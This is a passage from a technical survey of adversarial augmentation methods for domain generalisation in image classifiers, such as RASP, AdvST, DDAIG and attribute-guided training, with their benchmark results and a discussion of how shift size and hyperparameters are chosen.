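These gains varied across the corruptions. For one of the networks, Zhao and colleagues report improvements of about 25% over ordinary training on several kinds of noise and on glass blur, but slight losses on fog, brightness and contrast. M-ADA shows a similar though weaker pattern. At the highest severity, it gained 25 points on shot noise, 15 on frost and only 3 on fog. Removing the norm bound lets an image move further from the original, but the search still adjusts every pixel separately and is much more likely to find fine-grained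 patterns that resemble noise than a smooth change across the whole scene.

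## Searching over styles, named transformations and generators

To avoid the noise-like patterns that pixel-level searches tend to find, another group of methods gives the adversary different controls. It chooses the parameters $\omega$ of a transformation $T_\omega$, such as the angle of a rotation, and the transformation produces the new image:

$$\max_{\omega\in\Omega}\; L(\theta,T_\omega(x),y)$$

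Here $\Omega$ is the set of allowed parameter values. Researchers pick transformations they expect to preserve the label, so $\Omega$ can include values that move an input far outside an ordinary pixel ball.

If the transformation is differentiable, the search can still use gradient steps. For a brightness factor $\omega$ that turns each pixel value $x_i$ into $x'_i=\omega x_i$, the chain rule gives

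$$\frac{dL}{d\omega}=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}$$

Suppose brightening the left half of an image would raise the loss, and brightening the right half would lower it by the same amount. A pixel-level adversary would brighten the left half and darken the right. An adversary that can only adjust a single brightness factor for the whole image would leave it unchanged, because the two effects cancel. With so few parameters, this adversary can hardly exploit the peculiarities of individual pixels, and it can make large changes to the image without producing noise.

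The drawback is that the adversary can find only the shifts that its transformations can produce. Drawing $\omega$ at random takes less compute than searching for it, and varied transformations might help a model just as much without the search, so the most informative experiments include random transformations as a control.

### Style statistics

Kim and Han (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization*, let the adversary adjust feature statistics, as AdvBN does. Their method, RASP, computes a mean and a standard deviation per channel for each image instead of for a whole batch, and searches for a separate shift for each image. It first picks a wrong class $y'$ at random. If $\tilde f$ stands for the features with their original style removed, the shifted features are $f_t=\sigma_t\tilde f+\mu_t$, and each step updates the means by

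$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t-s\,\|\mu_0\|_2\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\mu}L(\theta,f_t,y')\big)$$

The standard deviations follow the same rule. The step has a minus sign because lowering the loss for the wrong class makes the model more likely to choose it. Kim and Han argue that moving towards a particular class gives more realistic styles than moving away from the correct one. The benefit in their test was small. Average accuracy on PACS was 84.7% with random target classes and 84.1% without them.

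RASP has no norm bound and no clip. It takes at most five steps and stops earlier if the model's probability for the correct class falls below 0.8. It therefore doesn't change images that start below 0.8. The penalty method of Volpi and colleagues, by contrast, mostly shifts images that are difficult for the model.

RASP uses a small step length $s$, which is 2/255 in a layer with 64 channels and less in layers with more. If all 64 channels had the same mean $m$, the norm $\|\mu_0\|_2$ would be $8m$. One step would then change each mean by about 6% of $m$, and five steps by at most 31%, whereas AdvBN's main setting lets a mean more than double. But RASP's steps have the same absolute length in every channel, so a mean that is a tenth of the typical value could change by three times its own size over five steps. The update also doesn't prevent a small standard deviation from becoming negative,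 which would reverse the channel's pattern.

Large style shifts can also damage what the model learns from the source domains. To counter this, RASP runs a second, unshifted pass through the network. It mixes the style-free features of the two passes in random proportions and gives the mixture the shifted style. Without this mixing, accuracy on PACS was a point lower, at 83.7%.

Kim and Han trained on all domains but one and tested on the domain left out. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for their method and for the best competing method that was not tuned separately for each target domain.

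| Test set | Network | Ordinary training | RASP | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 78.3 | 84.7 | 85.5 (StyleNeophile) |
| OfficeHome | ResNet-18 | 63.9 | 67.3 | 65.9 (StyleNeophile) |
| OfficeHome | ResNet-50 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 71.2 (CrossGrad) |
| DomainNet | ResNet-18 | 38.3 | 42.6 | 40.0 (StyleNeophile) |
| DomainNet | ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 47.2 | 46.5 (SWAD) |

RASP raised accuracy on drawings and paintings in all three test sets, but its results on photographs were mixed. On PACS, accuracy on photographs fell from 95.6% to 94.1%, while accuracy on sketches rose from 68.4% to 80.1%. Accuracy on photographs also fell by about a point on DomainNet but rose by one to two points on OfficeHome.

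It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the adversary. StyleNeophile creates styles that differ from those it has already produced, but it doesn't optimize them to fool the classifier. It did slightly better than RASP on PACS. MixStyle, which blends the statistics of different images, reached 83.7%, though it uses domain labels. The case for an adversary is stronger on DomainNet, where RASP beat StyleNeophile by 2.6 points with both networks.

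In 2022, a year before RASP, Zhong and colleagues introduced adversarial style augmentation (AdvStyle) for segmenting urban scenes. Kim and Han describe it as an attack on the input image and list its average accuracy on PACS as 78.8%, only half a point above ordinary training. This result is a weak basis for judging AdvStyle, which was designed to label street scenes rather than classify objects. When Kim and Han applied their own search to the colour statistics of the input image, accuracy was 81.4%, well below the 84.7% from shifting features at three depths in the network. Shifting only at the deepest of the three gave 80.5%, compared with 83.0% at either of the others. AdvBN also did worst at its deepest position.

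### Named transformations

Changing an image's style statistics can't rotate or resize it. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) instead builds its adversary from 12 standard image transformations. Nine have adjustable parameters: rotation, translation, shear, scale, contrast, sharpness, inversion, solarisation (which reverses an image's tones) and a shift in hue, saturation and brightness. The search doesn't adjust the other three, which equalise contrast, reduce the number of colour levels and cut out part of the image.

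For each source image, AdvST draws a combination of up to three transformations and then improves its parameters by gradient ascent:

$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t+\beta\,\nabla_\omega\Big\{L(\theta,T_\omega(x),y)-\lambda\,\|z(T_\omega(x))-z(x)\|^2\Big\}$$

The penalty on feature distance, weighted by $\lambda$, comes from Volpi and colleagues. A variant called AdvST-ME adds the entropy term from ME-ADA. Each search starts from an original source image, so shifts do not build up across rounds. The model trains on the originals and the shifted copies from the last two to five rounds.

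#### A worked example

Suppose the only parameter is a brightness factor $\omega$ that starts at 1 and has a valid range of 0.5 to 1.5. This example uses $\beta=5$ and $\lambda=10$, as Zheng and colleagues do on PACS, and the other numbers are invented. The loss has a constant slope of $-0.08$, so darkening the image raises it. The squared feature distance is $0.004(\omega-1)^2$, so the penalty contributes a slope of $-0.08(\omega-1)$.

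| Step | Factor before | Slope of loss | Slope from penalty | Factor after gradient step | Factor after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.032 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.040 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

On the first step, the penalty has no effect because the features have not moved yet. On the second, it slows the search but doesn't stop it, and projection returns the factor to 0.5. A pixel value of 200 has now fallen to 100, a change more than twelve times the usual CIFAR10 radius of 8, but the picture has only become darker.

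Without projection, every step would multiply the factor by 0.6, and the image would approach solid black. A search with a penalty can therefore converge to an image with no information left if the feature distance grows too slowly. In a real network, a nearly black image would probably have very different features, so the penalty would rise faster than in this example.

The projection was added for the illustration. The published AdvST update does not clip the parameters it learns, so the search is limited by the penalty and the number of steps, at most 20 on digits and 50 on PACS. The search also stops early once the loss changes by less than 0.1 between steps.

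#### Results

For the digit experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the first 10,000 images of MNIST. RandAugment, one of the methods they compared, applies standard transformations at random.

| Training | SVHN | SYN | MNIST-M | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 39.7 | 52.7 | 76.9 | 49.3 |
| Penalty method of Volpi and colleagues | 35.5 | 45.3 | 60.4 | 77.3 | 54.6 |
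| ME-ADA | 42.6 | 50.4 | 63.3 | 81.0 | 59.3 |
| RandAugment | 54.8 | 59.6 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 66.4 |
| AdvST | 67.5 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 94.8 | 80.1 |

RandAugment uses no adversary, but it averages seven points higher than the better of the two pixel-level searches. So on these test sets, the kind of change matters more than whether an adversary chose it.

AdvST is nearly 14 points better still, but besides the search, it differs from RandAugment in training with a contrastive loss, which draws together the features of images in the same class, and a term that discourages overconfident predictions. In an ablation of AdvST-ME, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 77.0% with the adversarial transformations, and to 80.0% with both extra terms as well. The ablation didn't test the same 12 transformations at random settings, so it can't show how much the gradient steps contribute.

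On the other benchmarks, AdvST had a large lead on PACS but almost none on DomainNet. With a ResNet-18 trained on the photos in PACS, AdvST averaged 64.1% on the other three domains, compared with 52.5% for the next best method and 37.8% for the penalty method. On sketches alone, it led the next best method by more than 20 points. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes and harder target domains, the same type of network trained on real photographs reached 27.1% with AdvST, compared with 26.9% with a method called ACVC and 26.3% with RandAugment.

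Zheng and colleagues also removed one transformation at a time from the digit experiment. Translation mattered most on average because accuracy on SYN depended on it, but removing it improved accuracy on MNIST-M. Scaling helped most on USPS, whose digits are larger than MNIST's. The best set of transformations therefore depends on the target domain, and none of the 12 would simulate falling snow.

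### Search without gradients

Many image transformations have no useful gradient, so Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, try combinations and measure accuracy on each. Their set has ten transformations, mostly of colour and contrast, with up to 30 strength levels each and 211 settings in total. This allows about 9.4 million sequences of three transformations. The strongest level of each transformation and the length of the sequence limit the size of the shift.

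The adversary looks for one sequence that harms the model on a whole batch of images, as AdvBN looks for one shift per batch. Volpi and Murino compare random search, which tries many sequences and keeps the most damaging one, with evolutionary search. Evolutionary search maintains a small population of sequences, favours those that lower accuracy, and creates new ones by recombining them and changing some steps at random.

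An MNIST classifier with 99.3% accuracy on unaltered images fell to 16.0% under the worst transformation sequence from 10,000 random trials. Evolutionary search needed only 1,000 trials per run to find sequences that lowered accuracy to 12.2%. But such sequences are rare, and the classifier stayed accurate under a large share of the random ones.

The training method alternates between updating the model and searching for a damaging sequence, which it adds to a list of transformations for later updates. Volpi and Murino include an important control, a model trained on random sequences from the same set. The averages in the last column are computed from their results.

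| Training on MNIST | SVHN | SYN | MNIST-M | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5 | 47.7 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 56.1 |
| Penalty method of Volpi and colleagues | 39.1 | 48.2 | 59.5 | 81.9 | 57.2 |
| Random sequences | 39.5 | 60.3 | 75.1 | 83.2 | 64.5 |
| Random search | 47.4 | 62.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 | 68.5 |
| Evolutionary search | 48.9 | 62.2 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 69.2 |

Random sequences provide about 8 of the 13 points gained over ordinary training, and searching for harmful sequences adds nearly 5. Most of the gain from searching comes from SVHN and MNIST-M. On SVHN, results varied by about five points between runs.

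Zheng and colleagues list random search at 68.5% and their own method, AdvST, at 80.1%. The random search models trained on 50,000 MNIST images, while AdvST reached its result with a LeNet trained on a fifth as many, so its lead is more impressive than it looks in their table. AdvST probably leads because it can move, rotate and resize digits, while the older set of transformations used in random search contains no geometric ones.

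Evolutionary search also helped in a second experiment. Volpi and Murino trained classifiers on CIFAR10 and tested them on STL, another collection of small photographs. Accuracy was 46.6% after ordinary training, 50.3% with random sequences and 53.4% with evolutionary search. For segmenting street scenes, they tested only against sequences from their own set. Under the worst sequence that evolutionary search found, pixel accuracy was 31.1% after ordinary training and 81.1% after training with random sequences. Using evolutionary search during training added only another point.

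Their objective does not check that the transformations preserve labels. They rely on choosing mild transformations and short sequences, and they acknowledge that a proper formulation would need an explicit constraint. A face-detection experiment shows why the constraint is needed, since some of the most damaging sequences worked because parts of the face, such as the nose, were no longer visible.

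*Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combines adversarial geometric changes with random colour changes. A small network takes each image and outputs the six numbers of an affine transformation, which can rotate, move, stretch and shear the image. The network learns to make the classifier's predictions on the transformed image differ from those on the original, while the classifier learns to keep them the same. The network's objective has no penalty on the size of the transformation. Colour changes stay random because their gradients are mostly unavailable.

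On CIFAR10-C, adversarial geometric transformations alone beat the full set of random transformations on most corruptions, although none of the corruptions is a rotation. On PACS, Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial geometric transformations also beat random ones, but random colour changes did best of the individual strategies. The PACS comparison comes from domain adaptation, in which the model also sees unlabelled target images. It suggests that random changes from a well-chosen family can help more than adversarial changes from a less relevant one.

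### Attributes specified in advance

Engineers sometimes know what kind of change to expect but not how large it will be. For example, they may know that a camera could tilt but not by how much. In *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues describe each image by a list of attributes $\alpha$ and let the adversary change them.

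Their stated objective is a familiar worst case, with a radius on the attributes instead of the pixels. The algorithm does something different. It has no projection, and it updates the attributes by

$$\alpha'\leftarrow\alpha'-\mu\,\nabla_{\alpha'}\Big\{L_{\mathrm{cls}}-\beta\big(\lambda_1\|z-z'\|^2+\lambda_2\|\alpha-\alpha'\|^2\big)\Big\}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the features of the original and the new image. The first term keeps the classification loss low, and the others reward distance from the original in features and attributes. So the search looks for unfamiliar images that the model still classifies correctly, not for images that fool it. This offers some protection for the label, but only as far as the model's own judgement is reliable.

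The weight $\beta$, the learning rate $\mu$ and the number of steps (10 to 15) limit the shift. In two of the three experiments, the learning rate is 0.00005. At that rate, 15 steps would change an attribute by at most 0.00075 times the largest gradient, which is almost nothing unless the gradients are huge. The pseudocode doesn't give the starting values of $\alpha'$. If they differ from the original attributes, they may affect the new images more than the search does.

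#### Objects and rotations

The first experiment uses CLEVR-Singles, computer-generated pictures of single objects in eight colours. The model has to name the colour while size, shape, material or position changes. A conditional generator trained on the same source images edits these attributes. In the harder test, all training objects lie in the northern half of the scene and all test objects in the southern half. Accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 65.5% for M-ADA and 69.5% for attribute-guided training. The gain may not have been larger because the generator had no southern examples.

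With a high $\beta$, the generator put several objects of different colours into one picture, so the original colour label no longer applied. Changing a named attribute can therefore make the label invalid if the generator makes the change imperfectly.

Geometric transformations need no learned generator, because a short formula can rotate, move and resize a digit. Gokhale and colleagues trained on ordinary MNIST and tested on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, translated by up to 10 pixels and scaled by factors from 0.7 to 1.3.

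| Training | Rotation | Translation | Scale | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 27.7 | 95.8 | 21.9 |
| Penalty method of Volpi and colleagues | 86.1 | 29.1 | 97.9 | 23.1 |
| M-ADA | 87.4 | 29.3 | 98.3 | 22.7 |
| Attribute-guided | 84.9 | 53.0 | 96.1 | 41.4 |

Pixel-level training barely helps with translation, as one would expect from a search that can't move parts of an image. On rotation and scale, though, M-ADA does better than Gokhale and colleagues' method, which is given those transformations in advance. They attribute this to many test digits having been changed only slightly, and their method did better than M-ADA when they made the changes more severe. Raising the share of generated images from 30% to 70% of the training set also improved their method's accuracy on the combined test, to about 50%.

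#### Comparison with pixel-level defences

For corrupted photographs, the attributes are the strengths of a blur and of random noise. A ResNet-26 is tested on the most severe level of CIFAR10-C. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against PGD attacks on pixels, is the competing method closest to bounded adversarial training.

| Training | Unaltered | Weather | Blur | Noise | Digital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
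| Ordinary | 90.6 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 71.6 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 83.5 | 60.9 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 68.5 | 70.0 |
| Attribute-guided | 89.3 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 65.8 | 71.6 | 72.3 |

The pixel defence gained 30 points on noise but lost nearly 10 on weather and 7 on unaltered images. Attribute-guided training gained on both noise and weather, and lost little on unaltered images. Its average lead is only 2.3 points. Its two attributes, blur and noise, are also two of the four corruption categories in the test, so those categories were not really unseen. The gain on snow, frost and fog is better evidence of generalisation, because neither attribute represents weather directly.

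Gokhale and colleagues describe earlier methods such as M-ADA as restricted to norm-based perturbations, but those methods use a penalty instead of a norm ball. Their table lists the penalty method at 58.3% and M-ADA at 65.6%. These figures match the results of Qiao and colleagues, whose ordinary model reached only 56.2% on this test. M-ADA gained 9.4 points over its own baseline, and attribute-guided training gained 5.9 over a much stronger baseline. The corruption results therefore don't show that searching over attributes beats searching over pixels, though the translation results do, at least for a shift that pixel steps cannot produce.

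### Networks that produce the shift

A search over parameters has to start afresh for each image. A generator can instead learn to produce a suitable shift in a single pass. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation*, train three networks together: a label classifier, a domain classifier that learns to tell the source domains apart, and a transformation network $G$ that produces

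$$x'=x+\lambda\,G(x)$$

Training $G$ lowers the label classifier's loss on $x'$ and raises the domain classifier's loss. A successful $G$ turns a cartoon of a horse into an image that the label classifier still classifies as a horse but that no longer clearly belongs to any source domain. Because $G$ is adversarial only with respect to the domain, the method, known as DDAIG, needs domain labels and at least two source domains.

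DDAIG's shifts are bounded. The last layer of $G$ produces values between $-1$ and 1, so no pixel value can move by more than $\lambda$, which Zhou and colleagues set to values from 0.1 to 0.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest of these is about three times the usual CIFAR10 radius, so the shifts stay within a loose norm ball, and $G$ learns their direction. The changes are visible. In one example, the network adds green and pink to the background of an elephant picture and strengthens the texture of the elephant's body.

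In the digit experiments, the model was trained on three of MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN and SYN and tested on the fourth. DDAIG raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 77.6%, while CrossGrad, which adds the domain classifier's gradient directly to the image, reached 75.8%. But the 77.6% average uses the best value of $\lambda$ for each target domain, which a researcher can't identify without target data. With any single value, DDAIG's average was between 76.6% and 76.8%, still an improvement but with roughly half the lead over CrossGrad. Kim and Han make the same objection to DDAIG's results on PACS and OfficeHome.

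A model trained only on the generated images averaged 72.9%, slightly worse than ordinary training. But training on both generated and original images helped even with a shift that the pixel changes were not designed to imitate. On MNIST digits rotated by 50 degrees, DDAIG scored 40.3%, compared with 30.1% for CrossGrad. Adding a component that could rotate and stretch the image raised DDAIG's score to 46.6%.

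Adversarially learned transformations (ALT), a later method from the same group as attribute-guided training, also uses a network to produce the shift. It trains this network against the label classifier, so it doesn't need domain labels and can work with a single source domain.

Four of these methods have results on PACS with a ResNet-18 trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. The figures come from separate papers, apart from the two that share a baseline of 78.3%.

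| Method | What the adversary controls | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvStyle | Style of the input image | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Adversarial and random transformations | Affine transformation, with random colour changes | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| DDAIG | Weights of a generator | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| RASP | Feature statistics at three depths | 78.3 | 84.7 |

RASP has the highest score and the largest gain, but it leads DDAIG by only 1.6 points. MixStyle, which uses no adversary, would rank between them.

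### Hidden layers and image generators in recent work

Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used small networks. More recent work has returned to perturbing hidden layers. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) proposes Learning to Perturb Activations (LPA), which adds one shift $\delta_c$ to a chosen hidden layer for all images of class $c$. LPA computes this shift with PGD, using the average gradient over the class. Averaging should cancel a lot of what is specific to one image, much as the single brightness factor does.

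LPA shifts features, but it is still a bounded method because it keeps the shift within a Euclidean ball. It takes three steps whose combined length is twice the ball's radius, and projects the shift back into the ball after each step. The radius is smaller in earlier layers because the rest of the network can amplify an early shift. LPA can also lower the loss for some classes instead of raising it, which is useful when some classes have far more examples than others. For domain generalisation, it raises the loss for every class.

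If each class has its own shift, the shift depends on the correct label during training, so a network could learn to use the shift itself as a clue to the class. That clue is missing at test time. RASP avoids this problem by drawing its target class at random.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, LPA lowered the error of a ResNet-110 to 21.92%, 0.73 points below an earlier method that perturbs only the network's final scores. The test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so this result gives little evidence about performance on new domains. Li also reports gains over existing methods in domain generalisation, using a ResNet-50 on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita.

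PAPT and its extension PAPT++ instead search for adversarial prompts that steer an image generator. A prompt can specify a background or drawing style that no short list of transformations contains. But like foundation models, these generators were probably trained on many sketches and paintings, so a high score on PACS would be weak evidence that adversarial training had prepared the model for an unknown domain.

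## What happens when the shift is too large, and how its size is chosen

None of the searches over styles, transformations and generators checks whether a person would still give the shifted image its original label. The penalty, the parameter ranges or the number of steps must therefore limit the shift, and a researcher has to choose them without seeing the target domain. In the published experiments, a moderately wrong choice usually lowers accuracy by only a point or two, but the researchers mostly measured that drop on the test domains themselves.

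### How oversized shifts do harm

A shifted image keeps its original label even when that label no longer fits. The infinite cost that Zheng and colleagues put on changing a label does not prevent this mismatch. For example, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. If the search reaches that angle, the loss is high because the network classifies the image as a 9, and the next round of training teaches it to classify that shape as a 6.

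The damage depends on how common such images are. Suppose that 80% of the training images that look like a 9 are real nines, and the rest are upside-down sixes labeled "6". Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these proportions, so the best possible model gives "9" a probability of 80%, and its average loss on these images can't fall below 0.50. It still classifies the real nines correctly, but it would answer "6" if the upside-down sixes outnumbered them.

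An even larger shift may leave features that fit no label, which is one explanation Shu and colleagues give for AdvBN's poor results after stage 4. If the features contain no information about the class, the best prediction is each class's frequency. With seven equally common classes, the loss is then about 1.95. Training can lower the loss further only by making the network memorise individual examples, which doesn't help with a new domain.

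Large shifts can also lower accuracy on the source domain. In *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet falls as AdvBN's adversary takes more steps. *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues, 2023) found a similar drop with random transformations. It widened the range of strengths in TrivialAugment, which applies one random transformation at a random strength to each image. Average accuracy over five DomainBed data sets rose from 64.7% to 65.0% in new domains but fell from 84.4% to 84.0% in the source domains. This drop is not inevitable, since AdvST slightly raised source accuracy on all three of its main benchmarks, for example from 98.5% to 99.7% on the photographs in PACS.

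Finally, a model can learn to ignore useful evidence even when every shifted image still fits its label, as the unbounded model in the two-feature example does. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes data augmentation as "feature removal", because a model trained on altered copies becomes insensitive to whatever the alteration changes. For example, large changes of hue teach a model to ignore colour, which helps with pencil sketches but hurts if it must tell lemons from limes in colour photographs. In AdvST's results, resizing similarly helps on USPS but hurts on SVHN, although Zheng and colleagues do not establish why.

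### How accuracy changes with strength

In the 2020 version of their paper, Shu and colleagues trained AdvBN with five bounds. The results for a bound of 1.1 match those of the AutoAugment network with the shift after stage 2, so the first row of the table shows AutoAugment without AdvBN. The step counts follow from the rule that links them to the bound.

| Bound ε | Steps of 0.2 | Range of each multiplier | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Stylized ImageNet accuracy |
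|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AdvBN | 0 | 1 | 72.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 69.4 | 13.3 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 69.0 | 13.5 |
| 1.1 | 6 | −0.1 to 2.1 | 68.6 | 14.1 |
| 1.3 | 7 | −0.3 to 2.3 | 68.3 | 13.2 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 68.8 | 13.1 |

Most of the benefit appears at the weakest setting, which lets a channel's variation grow or shrink by half. This setting gains 2.7 points on ImageNet-C, where the largest gain is 3.8, and 5.1 points on Stylized ImageNet, where the largest is 5.9. Tripling the bound changes either score by about a point at most. The choice of layer makes a larger difference.

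Performance changes only slightly with the size of the shift, but it worsens when the shift is too large. ImageNet-C error is lowest at a size of 1.3, while accuracy on Stylized ImageNet peaks at 1.1. Differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance, so the exact best sizes are uncertain.

The bound and the number of steps rise together, so the sweep doesn't separate their effects. But the bound shortens a multiplier's path by at most 0.1 at every strength, so the number of steps probably accounts for nearly all of the effect.

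*Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* plots the results against the number of steps instead. As the number of steps grows, performance on the ImageNet variants improves and then gets worse. According to the researchers, small perturbations change the features too little to help in other domains, and very large ones make them too noisy.

AdvST is similarly insensitive to its penalty weight $\lambda$. When Zheng and colleagues varied $\lambda$, average accuracy in the target domains dropped by at most 1.94% on digits and 1.47% on PACS. They recommend small values such as 1 or 10, although their main digit experiments use 100. The step count and the early stopping rule still limit the search when the penalty is weak, so these results do not show that shifts of any size are safe.

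### Ways to limit the damage

#### Training on clean examples

AdvBN's loss on unshifted features protects accuracy on the source domain and limits the harm when a shift makes labels wrong. If a training set has equal numbers of sixes and nines and the adversary turns every one upside down, at least half of the images that look like a 9 still have the label "9", because the model also trains on the clean images.

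A clean-data loss helps only to the extent that the target domain resembles the source. It does not stop a model from discarding a feature that the adversary can shift without limit. In the two-feature example, adding an equally weighted clean loss has the same effect as halving $\rho^2$, so the shifting feature still gets no weight when the shift is unbounded.

#### Keeping predictions consistent

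Another option is to penalise the model when its predictions for the original and the shifted image differ. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, mention AugMix, which combines random image transformations and keeps the predictions consistent with a Jensen–Shannon loss. For two lists of class probabilities $p$ and $q$, with average $m=(p+q)/2$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

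$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j\log\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the predictions agree and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, which limits how much each ruined image can contribute to an update. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the model gives the recorded class a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9, so a few ruined images can dominate the update.

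Training the model to match its prediction for the original image still assumes that the shifted image has the same correct label. If a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9, this training pushes the model towards answering 6, as copying the label would, though less strongly. It also relies on the prediction for the original image being right, so methods normally combine it with an ordinary loss on labelled images.

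#### Rejecting extreme changes

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues make a mildly and a strongly altered copy of each image, then use a reward to choose between them. In the version that needs no domain labels, the reward for a copy $\tilde x$ is

$$R(\tilde x)=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{student}}(\tilde x,y)-\lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}}(\tilde x,y)$$

The student is the classifier in training. The teacher has the same architecture, but its weights are a moving average of the student's past weights, which makes it steadier. The best copy is one that the student classifies poorly but the teacher still classifies correctly. The method trains on the strongly altered copy only if its reward is at least as high as the mildly altered copy's.

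For example, suppose the student and teacher losses are 0.3 and 0.2 on a mild copy, 2.0 and 1.0 on a strong copy, and 3.0 and 3.4 on an extreme copy. These losses are invented, but the values of $\lambda$ are the three that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues try.

| λ | Reward, mild | Reward, strong | Reward, extreme | Copies that beat the mild one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.72 | Strong and extreme |
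| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.20 | Strong only |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −2.12 | Neither |

$\lambda$ largely determines how much change the method allows. The researchers choose it using held-out source images, which favours smaller changes if large ones lower source accuracy.

Rejection raised average accuracy in new domains only from 65.0% to 65.2%, compared with 64.2% for ordinary training. In the source domains, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.5%, more than recovering what was lost by widening the range. Using the teacher as the final model raised accuracy in new domains to 67.0%, but averaging weights often makes a model more robust even without rejection. The comparison doesn't include an averaged model trained without rejection, so it is unclear how much of that gain comes from rejecting extreme images.

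Accuracy also depends on the choice of reward. On PACS, it was 81.8% when the first term used a domain classifier and the second used a label classifier, below the 84.2% of ordinary training. It was 86.1% when both terms used the same kind of classifier. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues suggest that the two losses are hard to balance because recognising domains is so much easier than recognising objects.

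These experiments use the test to reject random transformations, but it could also filter an adversary's output. What the model already recognises would then limit the shifts that pass, as it limits the adaptive radii of Balaji and colleagues.

#### Increasing the shift gradually

A researcher can also start with small shifts and enlarge them as the model improves. This assumes that each stage prepares the model for the next and that the labels remain valid at the largest size. Balaji and colleagues' instance-adaptive training works roughly this way.

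Running the penalty method of Volpi and colleagues for several rounds can have a similar effect, although no schedule sets how much the shift grows. AdvST's shifts, however, do not build up across rounds. Neither paper compares a growing shift with a constant one of the same final size, which would show whether the gradual increase helps.

### Choosing settings without target data

Removing $\epsilon$ leaves other settings to choose. AdvST, for instance, needs a penalty weight, a step length, a number of steps and a list of transformations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose such settings, and they compare three ways to do so:

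- Pooled source validation sets aside some images from every source domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them. It works best if the target domain resembles the sources.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one source domain, tests on it, and repeats this for each source. It treats the source and target domains as draws from a common population of domains.
- Test-domain validation uses labelled images from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it to show what better selection might achieve, but do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods.

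They ran nine algorithms on seven data sets. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Choosing settings by validation on pooled source data worked better than choosing them by validation on left-out domains. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any selection method.

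Much of the difference between the selection methods comes from Colored MNIST, a data set in which the relationship between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. The table gives accuracies for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a model to learn features that support the same final classifier in every domain. The averages without Colored MNIST are calculated from the published results.

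| Selection method | Ordinary, all seven sets | Ordinary, without Colored MNIST | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 67.0 | 69.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 68.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ordinary training by nearly 12 points if researchers choose its settings on the test domain, but does no better if they use validation data pooled from the source domains. On the other six datasets, the selection method changes the average for ordinary training by at most two points.

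Leaving domains out is impossible with a single source domain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes reserving a separate domain only for choosing settings, but this also requires a second domain. The remaining option is to use held-out source images, which in AdvBN's case would favour the fewest steps.

Having several source domains does not solve the problem either. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) developed a selection rule on two data sets, then tested it unchanged on 14 target domains from two others. The rule shortlisted the 16 of 64 combinations of settings with the best pooled validation accuracy, then chose the one with the best leave-one-domain-out score, which is the mean accuracy minus the standard deviation across the held-out sources. The average gain over pooled validation alone was 0.097 points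 (95% interval −0.685 to 0.960). The rule did better in five target domains and worse in nine, although its choices had better leave-one-domain-out scores in all 14.

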